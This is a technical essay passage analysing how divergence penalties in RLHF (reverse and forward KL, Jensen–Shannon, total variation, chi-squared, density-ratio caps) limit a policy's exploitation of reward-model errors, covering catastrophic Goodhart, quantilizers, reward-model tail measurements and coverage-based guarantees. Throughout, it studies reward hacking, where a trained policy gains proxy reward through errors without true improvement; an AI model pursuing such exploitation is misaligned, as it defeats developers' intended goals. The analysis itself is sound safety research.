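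With a total variation penalty, moving a unit of probability from one response to another adds at most β to the penalty. The best policy therefore keeps the reference probability of every response within β of the highest score and moves all other probability to the top-scoring response. Suppose β is 0.6, one common response scores 1 and another scores 0. The policy moves the second response's probability to the first, as a developer would hope. But if a response with a one-in-a-trillion probability under the reference scores 1.01, the policy moves all of the second response's probability to that rare response instead.

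Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build an example in which a developer cannot know that the top score is wrong. The reference chooses response a₀ with probability ½, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The developer collects n preference pairs and considers two reward functions. Both score a₀ at ½ and a₃ at 0. The first scores a₁ at 1 and a₂ at 0, and the second does the reverse.

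With a probability that does not shrink as n grows, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and training may choose the wrong one. If a₁ is truly the good response and the developer's reward favours a₂, a reverse KL penalty makes a₂ likelier than a₀ by a factor of

(1/n)·exp(1/(2β))

This factor exceeds 1 when β is below 1/(2 log n), or 0.036 for a million pairs. At that β, the policy gives a₂, whose true reward is zero, about half the time. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a penalty that adds chi-squared to reverse KL, which limits the probability of a₂ to about 1/(βn), or 0.003 percent in the same case.

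The Jensen–Shannon limit gives a worse result than either. For large n, the policy gives a₂ at least half the time whenever β is below about 1.2, or below about 0.3 if the developer quadruples the penalty to match curvature. This range of β stops narrowing once n is large, so making the erroneous response rarer no longer helps, whereas under reverse KL the range keeps narrowing as n grows, though only logarithmically.

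Huang and colleagues also derive limits on the density ratio for any reward function with a range of R. Up to constant factors, the ratio cannot exceed 1 + R/β under their combined penalty or exp(R/β) under reverse KL. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 and 22,026. Jensen–Shannon has no such limit once R exceeds 0.347β, because the two-class solution then gives a positive q however small p is, and q/p grows without bound as p shrinks.

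### The penalty as a discount on reward

A result from convex analysis explains why a finite tail slope has these effects. It treats the penalty as a discount that an imagined adversary applies to the reward of each response. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that maximising reward minus any convex penalty is equivalent to doing as well as possible against an adversary who lowers the reward but is penalised for changing it. The policy's penalty determines how heavily the adversary is penalised for each change. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) likewise shows that policy regularization is equivalent to uncertainty about the reward.

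For an f-divergence the argument takes a few steps. Let f\*(u) be the largest value of u·t − f(t) over all t ≥ 0, a function known as the convex conjugate of f. By this definition f(t) is at least u·t − f\*(u) for every u. Choose a discount d(y) for each response, set u = d(y)/β, multiply by β and average under the reference. The result is

β·D(π, π_ref) ≥ (average of d under π) − β·(average of f\*(d/β) under π_ref)

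The two sides are equal when d(y) = β·f′(t(y)), so this discount is the adversary's best choice. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive it as the gradient of the penalty. For reverse KL the discount is β log t, although they call this divergence the forward KL and write the coefficient as 1/β.

If u is greater than the tail slope L, then u·t eventually outgrows f(t), so f\*(u) is infinite. The adversary therefore cannot apply a discount above β·L to any response. When f has its minimum at t = 1, this ceiling is 0.347β for Jensen–Shannon, ½β for total variation and β for forward KL. Reverse KL and chi-squared have no ceiling. Making a response a million times more likely than under the reference brings a discount of 13.8β under reverse KL and about a million β under chi-squared.

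Under the best policy, every response with positive probability has the same reward after the discount. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition. In the two-class problem, the discount on the rare class minus the discount on the ordinary responses must therefore equal Δ. If Δ exceeds β·L, the discount on the rare class is less than Δ, so the discount on the ordinary responses must be negative, in effect a bonus. Under Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, that bonus becomes large only when the ordinary responses have lost most of their probability.

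For the one-in-a-million class with Δ = 10β, reverse KL puts a discount of 9.98β on the class and a bonus of 0.02β on everything else, so the ordinary responses stay close to their reference probabilities. Under Jensen–Shannon, the discount is 0.35β and the bonus is 9.65β, so the ordinary responses are left with almost no probability.

This reading also gives a performance guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues describe a set of altered rewards and prove that the policy's average reward under any of them is at least its average proxy reward minus the penalty. For reverse KL, the set allows any discounts d, subtracted from the proxy rewards, for which the average of exp(d/β) under the reference is at most 1. An adversary who raises all the ordinary rewards by 0.01β can then lower the reward of a one-in-a-million class by 9.2β, and that of a one-in-a-trillion class by 23β. A larger allowance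 for error on rarer classes is sensible if the reward model has seen fewer examples of them. Under Jensen–Shannon, no discount in the set exceeds 0.347β.

Husain and colleagues prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, but one should not read too much into this adversarial description alone. When there is only one choice to make, as with a complete response, and the policy gives every response some probability, indifference makes that reward the same for all responses, so every other policy is optimal for it too. The useful part of the guarantee is the size of the discounts it covers.

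### Implicit rewards in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Under a reverse KL penalty, the reward equals β log t for the best policy, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO therefore substitutes β log t, called the policy's implicit reward, for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to predict which response people preferred.

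Wang and colleagues extended the method to other divergences as f-DPO, with the implicit reward β·f′(t). For a preferred response with density ratio t₊ and a rejected one with ratio t₋, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is

σ(β·f′(t₊) − β·f′(t₋))

The ceiling on the discount also limits the implicit reward. In Wang and colleagues' form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the implicit reward is β log(2t/(1 + t)), which never exceeds β log 2. At β = 0.1, which they used in one set of experiments, this ceiling is 0.069. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, no increase in the preferred response's probability can raise the predicted preference above 51.7 percent.

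Fitting stronger preferences requires the rejected response to become less likely. A prediction of 73 percent needs a difference of 1 in implicit reward, which is possible only if the rejected response falls below 1/22,000 of its reference probability. Under reverse KL, the same prediction needs t₊ to be about 22,000 times t₋, which training can reach by making the preferred response more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both. Under forward KL, the implicit reward is −β/t, so the rejected response needs a smaller drop, to below a tenth of its reference probability.

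The ceiling also weakens the training signal for preferred responses. A small proportional increase in a response's probability raises its implicit reward at a rate of β under reverse KL and β/(1 + t) under Wang and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon penalty, where t is the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. When a preferred response is 99 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the Jensen–Shannon rate is one hundredth of the reverse KL rate. The bounded penalty therefore tends to limit how much further training raises the probability of responses in the preference data.

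The ceiling has the opposite effect on responses outside the data. Huang and colleagues prove that any policy with an implicit reward β·f′(t) is the best policy for that reward under the corresponding penalty, so the two-class thresholds also describe f-DPO policies. A Jensen–Shannon policy that draws half its responses from a class with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference assigns that class an implicit reward 1.1β above the rest, or 0.11 points at β = 0.1. For a reverse KL policy, the difference is 13.8β, or 1.38 points. A much smaller error in the implicit reward of responses that no one compared is therefore enough to produce this shift under Jensen–Shannon than under reverse KL.

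Huang and colleagues assume in their analysis that the implicit reward has a restricted range, and note that developers can enforce this by clipping. With their combined penalty, limiting the range to V also limits every density ratio to roughly V/β when V is larger than β. Limiting the range of a Jensen–Shannon implicit reward does not limit density ratios in this way, because ratios of a thousand and a million differ in implicit reward by only 0.001β.

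### Why a barrier at zero doesn't stop rare responses

Wang and colleagues' condition for f-DPO is that the derivative f′ must be invertible and zero must lie outside its domain (0 ∉ dom(f′)). Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon satisfy the condition, and total variation and chi-squared do not. A divergence that satisfies it does not necessarily resist rare responses, and chi-squared, which fails it, resists them most strongly of the five.

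The condition concerns density ratios t near zero. Because the policy's probabilities can't be negative, maximising the penalised reward involves an extra term for each response, which is zero whenever the response has a positive probability. If the term were not zero, the reward would no longer equal β·f′(t) plus a shared constant, and the substitution behind DPO would fail. When f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, the penalty reduction per unit of probability restored to a dropped response grows without limit as the amount restored approaches zero. The best policy therefore never drops a response completely, so the extra terms are all zero.

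Huang and colleagues describe the condition as a barrier that keeps every probability positive. Their proof doesn't use the behaviour of f′ at large t. The condition also differs from the earlier test of whether f(0) is finite. For reverse KL, f(0) is finite, so a policy that gives a response zero probability has a finite penalty. But f′ is infinite at zero, so the best policy under that penalty never gives a response zero probability.

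The chi-squared penalty has a finite derivative at zero, so its best policy can give ordinary responses zero probability. In the two-class problem, this happens once Δ reaches β/p. Brekelmans and colleagues analyze a similar case with two equally likely actions, scores of 1.1 and 0.8, and a penalty that grows with the cube of the density ratio. At β = 0.1 in the notation used here, the best policy gives the lower-scoring action zero probability, and the indifference condition no longer holds for that action.

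The combined penalty of Huang and colleagues has both properties because its derivative is t + log t, where t is the density ratio. The logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero, which provides the barrier that DPO needs, and the linear term makes the discount on a rare response grow in proportion to its density ratio. They show that their guarantees hold for any positive weight on the KL part, however small. Jensen–Shannon also has the barrier at zero, so it can be used in f-DPO, but it lacks the growth at large ratios. Its implicit reward is therefore nearly the same for a response that has become a thousand times more likely as for one that has become a million times more likely.

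## How far can reward-model errors be exploited inside each divergence limit?

A divergence limit caps the exploitation of reward-model errors only if large errors are rare enough under the reference policy. A total variation or Jensen–Shannon limit requires the errors to have a maximum. A reverse KL limit requires the probability of large errors to fall at least exponentially with their size, and a chi-squared limit requires only that the errors have finite variance. When the condition fails, some policies within the limit get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward.

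### The largest average error

The proxy reward is v + x, where v is the true reward and x is the reward model's error, shifted to average zero under the reference. If v and x are independent under the reference, a policy that multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on x leaves the average true reward unchanged, so its entire gain in proxy reward is error. If the divergence limit caps the average error, any proxy gain above that cap must be a true gain. Only the upper tail of x matters, because making underrated responses more likely lowers the proxy reward.

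For a divergence with a finite tail slope L, moving a share θ of all responses onto any class, however rare, gives a divergence of at most θ·L + f(1 − θ). Any positive divergence limit therefore allows some positive θ. Moving that share onto responses with errors above a level T raises the policy's average error to roughly θ·T. If the errors have no maximum, choosing a larger T can make the average error arbitrarily large. This applies to total variation, Jensen–Shannon and forward KL.

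For reverse KL, the convex-conjugate inequality behind the discount argument, applied to λx plus a suitable constant, gives

average of x under π ≤ [KL + log(average of exp(λx) under π_ref)] / λ

for every λ > 0. The right side is finite if exp(λx) has a finite average for at least one λ. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals λ²σ²/2. With a budget of K, the best choice is λ = √(2K)/σ, which gives a ceiling of σ√(2K). A policy reaches it by multiplying reference probabilities by exp(λx), which shifts the whole bell curve of errors upward. The ceiling is 4.5σ at a KL of 10 and 14σ at a KL of 100, so thin tails still leave room for large errors at the distances that reinforcement learning reaches.

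The average error under the policy equals the reference average of (t − 1)·x. If the chi-squared divergence is at most D, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this average to at most √(2D × variance of x). Errors that take only two values reach this bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove a matching identity: the chi-squared divergence, which they define without the factor of ½, is the largest value of (change in average)²/variance over all bounded functions of the outcome.

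A developer could also cap the density ratio itself, so that no response becomes more than C times as likely as it is under the reference. The average error is then at most C times the average of max(x, 0) under the reference, which is finite whenever the errors have a mean.

| Limit on the policy | Condition on large errors | Ceiling on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ δ | a maximum exists | δ × range of x |
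| Reverse KL ≤ K | exp(λx) has a finite average for some λ > 0 | σ√(2K) for normal errors |
| Chi-squared ≤ D | finite variance | √(2D × variance of x) |
| Density ratio ≤ C | finite mean | C × average of max(x, 0) |

The middle rows differ when errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The chance of an error above T falls roughly as 1/T³, which is fast enough for a finite variance but much slower than exponential. A chi-squared budget limits how far these errors can be exploited, but a reverse KL budget does not.

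### Density-ratio caps and quantilizers

The policy that earns the most proxy reward under a density-ratio cap of C is a quantilizer. It ranks responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction 1/C of the reference distribution, and samples from those responses in their original proportions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the idea as researcher Jessica Taylor's error-tolerant framework for software agents. Her abstract gives the example of a system built to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

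If some kind of harm averages c under the reference, it averages at most C·c under the quantilizer, because no response becomes more than C times likelier. When C is 100, harmful responses that the reference gives once in a million tries can occur at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which responses are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

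Best-of-n sampling satisfies the same kind of cap, because choosing the best of n draws makes no response more than n times as likely. The same guarantee therefore holds with C = n.

A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of responses discards nine tenths of what the reference produces, so its total variation distance from the reference is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Even so, it makes any harmful class of responses at most ten times more common, because it caps how much each response's probability can grow. Total variation doesn't reflect this cap because it measures only the total probability moved.

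*Embedded Agency* objects that a developer needs a reference distribution worth trusting, an estimate of its expected error, and a way to choose the acceptable risk. It adds that relaxing the limit seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A University of Cambridge notice for a reading session, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), includes the abstract of a paper by Ryan Carey. According to the abstract, quantilization has the better guarantee when the demonstrations are of adequate quality and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, either pure imitation or full optimization does better.

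### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the title phrase for an extreme case where optimizing a proxy yields arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the model had at the start. They prove that a KL penalty cannot rule this out when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that for every a > 0, the probability of an error above T exceeds e^(−aT) once T is large enough.

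Their first theorem says that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any target M and any ε > 0, another distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. The proof raises the total probability of values above T to c/T, keeping their relative proportions, and scales down everything else evenly. The mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly

(c/T) × log(1/p)

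where p is the original probability of a value above T. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than T, so the product goes to zero as T increases. Since c was arbitrary, the mean can be as high as one likes.

One illustration uses the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and raises the probability of values above T to T^(−0.8), slightly more than in the proof, so that the mean keeps growing as T increases. At T = 1,000, the average is about 6 and the KL divergence is 0.056. At T = 1,000,000, the average is about 24 and the KL divergence is 0.0005. The policy exploits the error less often as T increases, but the error grows enough to raise the average anyway. Over the same increase in T, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 7,000 to about 110 million.

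In RLHF, each token is added to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of complete texts therefore corresponds to a policy that generates them token by token, which lets Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. They conclude that if true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, then proxy reward can go to infinity as the KL divergence goes to zero, while true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference's. True reward cannot rise with it because a small KL divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly.

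The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy and an ordinary KL penalty, the objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might let true reward grow too. They expect a worse result when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. In their toy model, a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how severe that error is. Once proxy reward is large, the system loses little by lowering quality to make room for more severe exploitation, so they argue informally, without proof, that true reward would probably end near zero.

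If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then average true reward goes to infinity as the KL penalty's weight β goes to zero. The best policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp((v + x)/β), where v is true reward and x is the error. This splits into a factor for v and a factor for x, so when the two are independent, the error doesn't change the distribution of true reward at a given β. The result requires exp((v + x)/β) to have a finite average for every β > 0, which holds for normal tails but not for exponential ones. If v and x are normal with equal variance, half of any increase in the average proxy reward, v + x, is an increase in true reward.

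Without independence, the result can fail even when the errors look mild. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal and the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true reward. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors, and all others have none. As the proxy score being selected for increases, the selected responses eventually come only from this middle band, because only those responses have errors that can raise their scores. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, while direct calculation gives 1, the top of the band. In either case, true reward stops rising as the proxy score increases.

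The same division appears when a policy keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Kwa and colleagues prove, under some regularity conditions, that if error and true reward are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, average true reward returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. The density-ratio cap still bounds the average error at any fixed threshold, but raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone.

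### What reward-model tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written.

Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The authors lean towards light tails because Llama's texts are closer than random tokens to what a real reference policy produces.

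Random samples rarely have extreme scores, so the experiments also included a search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. It found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. The text's log probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produces this text 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gains only 0.026 in average reward. Keeping only Llama's highest-scoring texts would raise average reward far more at the same divergence.

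A policy that produces this text one time in a hundred is at a total variation distance of 0.01 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.0035. Producing it every time raises the reward by 2.57 and gives a KL divergence of 1,340, while total variation and Jensen–Shannon are close to their maximums of 1 and 0.69. The search result is reassuring about KL mainly because the text was so improbable, and improbability hardly affects the two bounded divergences.

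These measurements support light tails only over a limited range. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost nothing rarer than one in 16,000, and keeping only the best of them corresponds to a KL divergence of about 9. Policies in Ono and colleagues' experiments reached a divergence of around 100. The researchers who made the measurements note that their search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They also measured the proxy's scores rather than its errors. The scores can be light-tailed even when the errors are heavy-tailed, if true reward offsets the errors, although the researchers consider this unusual.

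Light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimization, which would not occur if errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on true reward, since pushing the error up may activate features that people dislike. Alternatively, they suggest, a stronger search might find heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones. If dependence is the reason, light tails limit how much proxy reward a policy can gain from error but do not stop true reward from falling.

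### Normal errors under a finite tail slope

With a finite tail slope, the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe can occur without heavy-tailed errors. If errors have no maximum, a policy can assign a small total probability θ to responses with errors above M/θ. The average error then reaches about M, for any target M, while the divergence shrinks to zero with θ. Even normally distributed errors, the standard example of harmless errors under reverse KL, can cause this failure.

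A Jensen–Shannon budget of 0.01, less than 2 percent of the maximum, allows a policy to draw 2.9 percent of its responses from any class, however unlikely under the reference. If the policy uses that share for responses with errors above 10 standard deviations (σ), which the reference produces with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, the average error rises by at least 0.29σ. If it uses the share for errors above 1,000σ, the average rises by at least 28σ, and the policy is still within the budget. The reverse KL divergences of these two policies from the reference are 1.4 and about 14,000.

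No actual reward model gives a score 1,000 standard deviations above its average to a text with probability 10^-200,000. As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, a model with a finite context window can take only finitely many texts as input, so its scores have a maximum. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. The same qualification applies here. Under a bounded penalty, the size of the largest error is what matters in practice, and normal-looking samples from the reference provide little evidence about it.

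### A total variation budget when rewards are bounded

Defenders of bounded divergences can reply that many real scores have a natural range. A judge that grades responses from 0 to 9 can't be wrong by more than nine points. Developers can clip other rewards to an interval. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and cite the common practice of clipping score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. They add that clipping can misrepresent the goal, as when a stock-trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

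If the true reward is bounded, a total variation budget gives a guarantee that does not depend on the proxy at all. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation equals the largest difference in averages between two distributions over all functions with values from 0 to 1. True reward, once rescaled, is such a function. A policy within a total variation distance of δ therefore satisfies

loss of average true reward ≤ δ × (range of true reward)

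This holds whatever errors the reward model makes and however the policy was trained. If people accept or reject each response, δ = 0.05 guarantees that the acceptance rate falls by at most five percentage points.

Kuhn and colleagues also solve for the best policy inside the budget. It takes probability δ from the reference's lowest-scoring responses and moves all of it to the highest-scoring response. Under a penalty, probability moves only if the top response leads by at least a threshold, but under a budget any lead is enough for the policy to move the whole δ. Total variation is the same wherever the removed probability goes, so sending some of it to the second-best response would lower the reward without reducing the divergence. If the top score is an error, a share δ of all responses now contains that error.

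The loss can be smaller than the guarantee allows, as in the three-response example from the beginning. With δ = 0.1, the best policy moves a tenth of all responses from the second, which has a true acceptability of 0.6, to the overrated third, which has 0.4. Average acceptability falls by 0.02, whereas the bound allows a tenth of the 0.5-point range, or 0.05. The loss is smaller because the proxy correctly ranked the second response below the first, so the policy gave up the less acceptable of the two.

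The guarantee tightly limits the loss of true reward only when δ is small, and useful training tends to need a large δ. Keeping the better of two sampled responses moves the policy by 0.25 in total variation. Best-of-4 moves it by 0.47 and best-of-16 by 0.78. Harmless changes of style also increase the distance. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two interchangeable words at each of 200 places, with equal probability, and training shifts the probabilities to 60 and 40 percent. The total variation distance between the two distributions over complete responses is then about 0.85. At that δ, the guarantee allows true reward to fall by 85 percent of its range.

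A KL limit gives the same kind of guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, with √(KL/2) in place of δ. The loss of true reward is at most a tenth of that reward's range at a KL of 0.02 and half of it at 0.5. The bound is uninformative from a KL of 2 upward, where it is at least 1, because total variation can never exceed 1. Best-of-n passes a KL of 2 at about n = 19, and reinforcement learning usually goes much further. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each policy's divergence from the average of the two policies shows that total variation is also at most √(2 × Jensen–Shannon), which becomes uninformative at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5.

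A KL budget above 2 still restricts rare classes, even though Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound there. At a KL of exactly 2, a policy can draw at most 18 percent of its responses from a class with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, and at most 8 percent from a one-in-a-trillion class. A total variation budget of δ allows slightly more than δ in both cases. A small δ is the stronger restriction if the reference often gives bad responses, but reverse KL can be stronger if they are extremely rare, even when its budget is above 2.

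### Estimating the worst case from reference samples

A developer could try to measure the danger in advance by sampling responses from the reference, having people rate them, and computing the worst average rating that any policy within the divergence limit could have. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, calculates how many samples this requires. The paper is about general planning under uncertainty, but the mathematical problem is the same.

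Whether the method works depends on the tail slope. If the slope is finite, the number of samples needed can be arbitrarily large, even for rewards between 0 and 1. Li considers a class of responses with probability p under the reference. With 1/(2p) samples or fewer, there is at least an even chance that none comes from the class, in which case the estimate shows no danger. But the true worst case stays above a fixed level no matter how small p is, because the budget allows a fixed share of responses to come from the class. No other estimation method avoids this problem. Li lists total variation, squared Hellinger and forward KL among the affected divergences, and the proof also covers Jensen–Shannon.

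If the tail slope is infinite, a single sample size is enough for every reference distribution. Let B be the largest absolute value of the reward and ε the desired precision. Li finds that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, chi-squared needs (B/ε)² samples at a fixed budget, and a density-ratio cap of C needs C·(B/ε)². For reverse KL with a budget of K, the number of samples grows exponentially in K·B/ε, and Li proves that no method can avoid this.

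That exponential makes the KL result much less useful at realistic budgets. If the policy is to draw a tenth of its responses from some class, a KL budget of 1 requires that class to have a reference probability of at least about two in a million. A KL budget of 10 requires only about 10⁻⁴⁵, so low that no realistic sample would contain such a response. A chi-squared budget of 10 requires about one in two thousand, and a density-ratio cap of 20 requires one in two hundred. A developer with a few tens of thousands of rated responses can check for reward-model errors in classes as common as these last two.

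Li notes that the difficulty for total variation disappears if the worst case may also include outcomes that the reference never gives. The calculation then uses the lowest possible reward, whether or not any sample attains it. For a developer with a known rating scale this is easy to apply. By the solution of Kuhn and colleagues with the signs reversed, the lowest average true reward within a total variation distance of δ is

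δ × (lowest possible reward) + (1 − δ) × (average over the lowest-rated 1 − δ of reference responses)

and ordinary samples suffice for the second term. In the three-response example, with acceptability on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, the result is 0.65, compared with 0.74 under the reference. The calculation is reliable because it assumes that the worst possible response exists and that training will find it.

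## Why do guarantees against overoptimization depend on coverage, and which penalties secure it?

A reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, so its scores are reliable mainly for similar responses. Coverage describes how well those responses represent another policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence measures coverage directly, and penalizing it leads to a guarantee against overoptimization. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and both KL divergences can be small when coverage is poor, and none of them gives the same guarantee on its own.

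### The coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio under the policy itself:

C^π = average of t under π = average of t² under π_ref = 1 + 2 × (chi-squared divergence)

The first two averages are equal because weighting responses by π is the same as weighting them by π_ref and multiplying by t. A higher coefficient means worse coverage. The reference has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that picks the truly best of 16 sampled responses has a coefficient of about 8.3. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 1/p, where p is the probability of that response under the reference.

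Some papers use the maximum density ratio instead, among them *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026). The maximum is never below the average and can be far above it. If a policy makes a class of responses a million times more likely but produces it only 1% of the time, the maximum ratio is a million and C^π is about 10,000.

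A guarantee bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of a competitor, which can be any policy a developer would like to match. In a single-policy coverage guarantee, the bound depends only on the competitor's coverage coefficient. In an all-policy guarantee, it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could have produced. That coefficient is enormous for a language model, since a policy that always returned the 200-token text from the earlier example would have a coefficient of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

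An all-policy guarantee is weak evidence for a penalty because, as Huang and colleagues point out, even an algorithm that maximises the learned reward with no penalty achieves one. A single-policy guarantee is harder to get and stronger. It implies that the trained policy does about as well as any competitor the data cover well, and that it is never much worse than the reference, which has a coefficient of 1. No algorithm can be guaranteed to match a competitor whose responses are absent from the data, because nothing in the data shows that those responses are good.

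### From errors under the reference to errors under the policy

Let e(y) be the learned reward minus the true reward, shifted to average zero under the reference, and let ε be its root-mean-square size there. Then

average of ∣e∣ under π = average of t·∣e∣ under π_ref ≤ √(average of t² under π_ref) × ε = √(C^π) × ε

This step, which statisticians call a change of measure, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the earlier chi-squared ceiling on exploitable error. The two sides are equal when the size of the error is proportional to t, so that the reward model is most wrong about the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. Optimization pushes towards that pattern because it raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates.

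Preference data determine only differences between scores. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the bound to the score difference between a response from π and one from π_ref, and get the same coefficient. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the coefficient as a factor that amplifies reward-model error.

Other divergences don't control this factor. Suppose training raises the probability of a class of responses from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01, scales the rest down evenly, and changes nothing else.

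| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 0.13 |
| Chi-squared | 5,000 |
| C^π | 10,000 |

The average error under this policy can be up to 100 times the root-mean-square error under the reference. It reaches that limit if the reward model is wrong by one point on every response in the class and right everywhere else. The root-mean-square error under the reference is then 0.0001, which no validation set would reveal, and the average error under the policy is 0.01.

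Reverse KL does bound coverage if the maximum density ratio M has a known limit. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses an inequality of this kind, which in the notation here is

C^π − 1 ≤ KL × (M − 1)² / (M log M − M + 1)

At M = 1,000,000 the multiplier is about 78,000. With a KL of 0.128, the inequality allows a coefficient of up to about 10,005, almost exactly its true value. The multiplier therefore has to be about this large, and a small KL does not guarantee a small coefficient when the density ratio can be large.

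The earlier total variation guarantee limits the loss from the policy in the table to one percent of the true reward's range. But the penalty for that first percent is so small that it may not prevent a loss of another fifty percent.

The coefficient can also exaggerate the danger. In the earlier example, training shifted 200 choices between interchangeable words from 50–50 to 60–40. Each shift multiplies C^π by 1.04, so it reaches about 2,550 for the whole response, although nothing of substance has changed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a measure that avoids this. For every reward model that training could have selected, they divide its average error under the competitor by its root-mean-square error on the data, then take the largest ratio. If none of those reward models' scores depend on which of the two words is used, the shift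 doesn't affect the ratio. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques appear unable to provide guarantees in terms of such tighter measures.

### How a chi-squared penalty cancels the error

Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, is the training method that Huang and colleagues built on the change-of-measure bound. It is f-DPO with the penalty that adds chi-squared to reverse KL, plus a clip. With t₊ and t₋ again the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, training maximises the sum over all pairs of

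log σ(clip[β·φ(t₊) − β·φ(t₋)]), where φ(t) = t + log t

DPO uses φ(t) = log t and does no clipping. χPO clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true reward. For a response that has become 100 times more likely, the implicit reward is 4.6β in DPO and 104.6β in χPO.

The guarantee comes from the chi-squared part of the penalty. The reverse KL part only supplies the barrier at zero that DPO needs.

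A simpler algorithm shows the argument with fewer constants. Fit a reward model, then choose the policy π̂ that maximises the learned reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. Write C\* for the competitor's coverage coefficient and Ĉ for that of π̂. The loss of true reward against the competitor is at most

[ε√C\* + (β/2)(C\* − 1)] + [ε√Ĉ − (β/2)(Ĉ − 1)]

The first bracket bounds how far the penalised objective can fall below the competitor's true expected reward, because of reward-model error and the penalty itself. The second bounds how far the objective can exceed the true expected reward of π̂. There is no third term because π̂ maximises the penalised objective, so it scores at least as high on it as the competitor.

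Ĉ is the dangerous quantity, since nobody knows in advance where optimization will lead. In the second bracket the error grows with √Ĉ and the penalty grows with Ĉ, so the penalty eventually wins. The bracket is largest at √Ĉ = ε/β and never exceeds ε²/(2β) + β/2. Adding everything up gives

loss ≤ ε√C\* + βC\*/2 + ε²/(2β)

and Ĉ has disappeared. At β = ε/√C\* the total is 2ε√C\*. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and a competitor whose coefficient is 4, the best β is 0.025 and the loss is at most 0.2.

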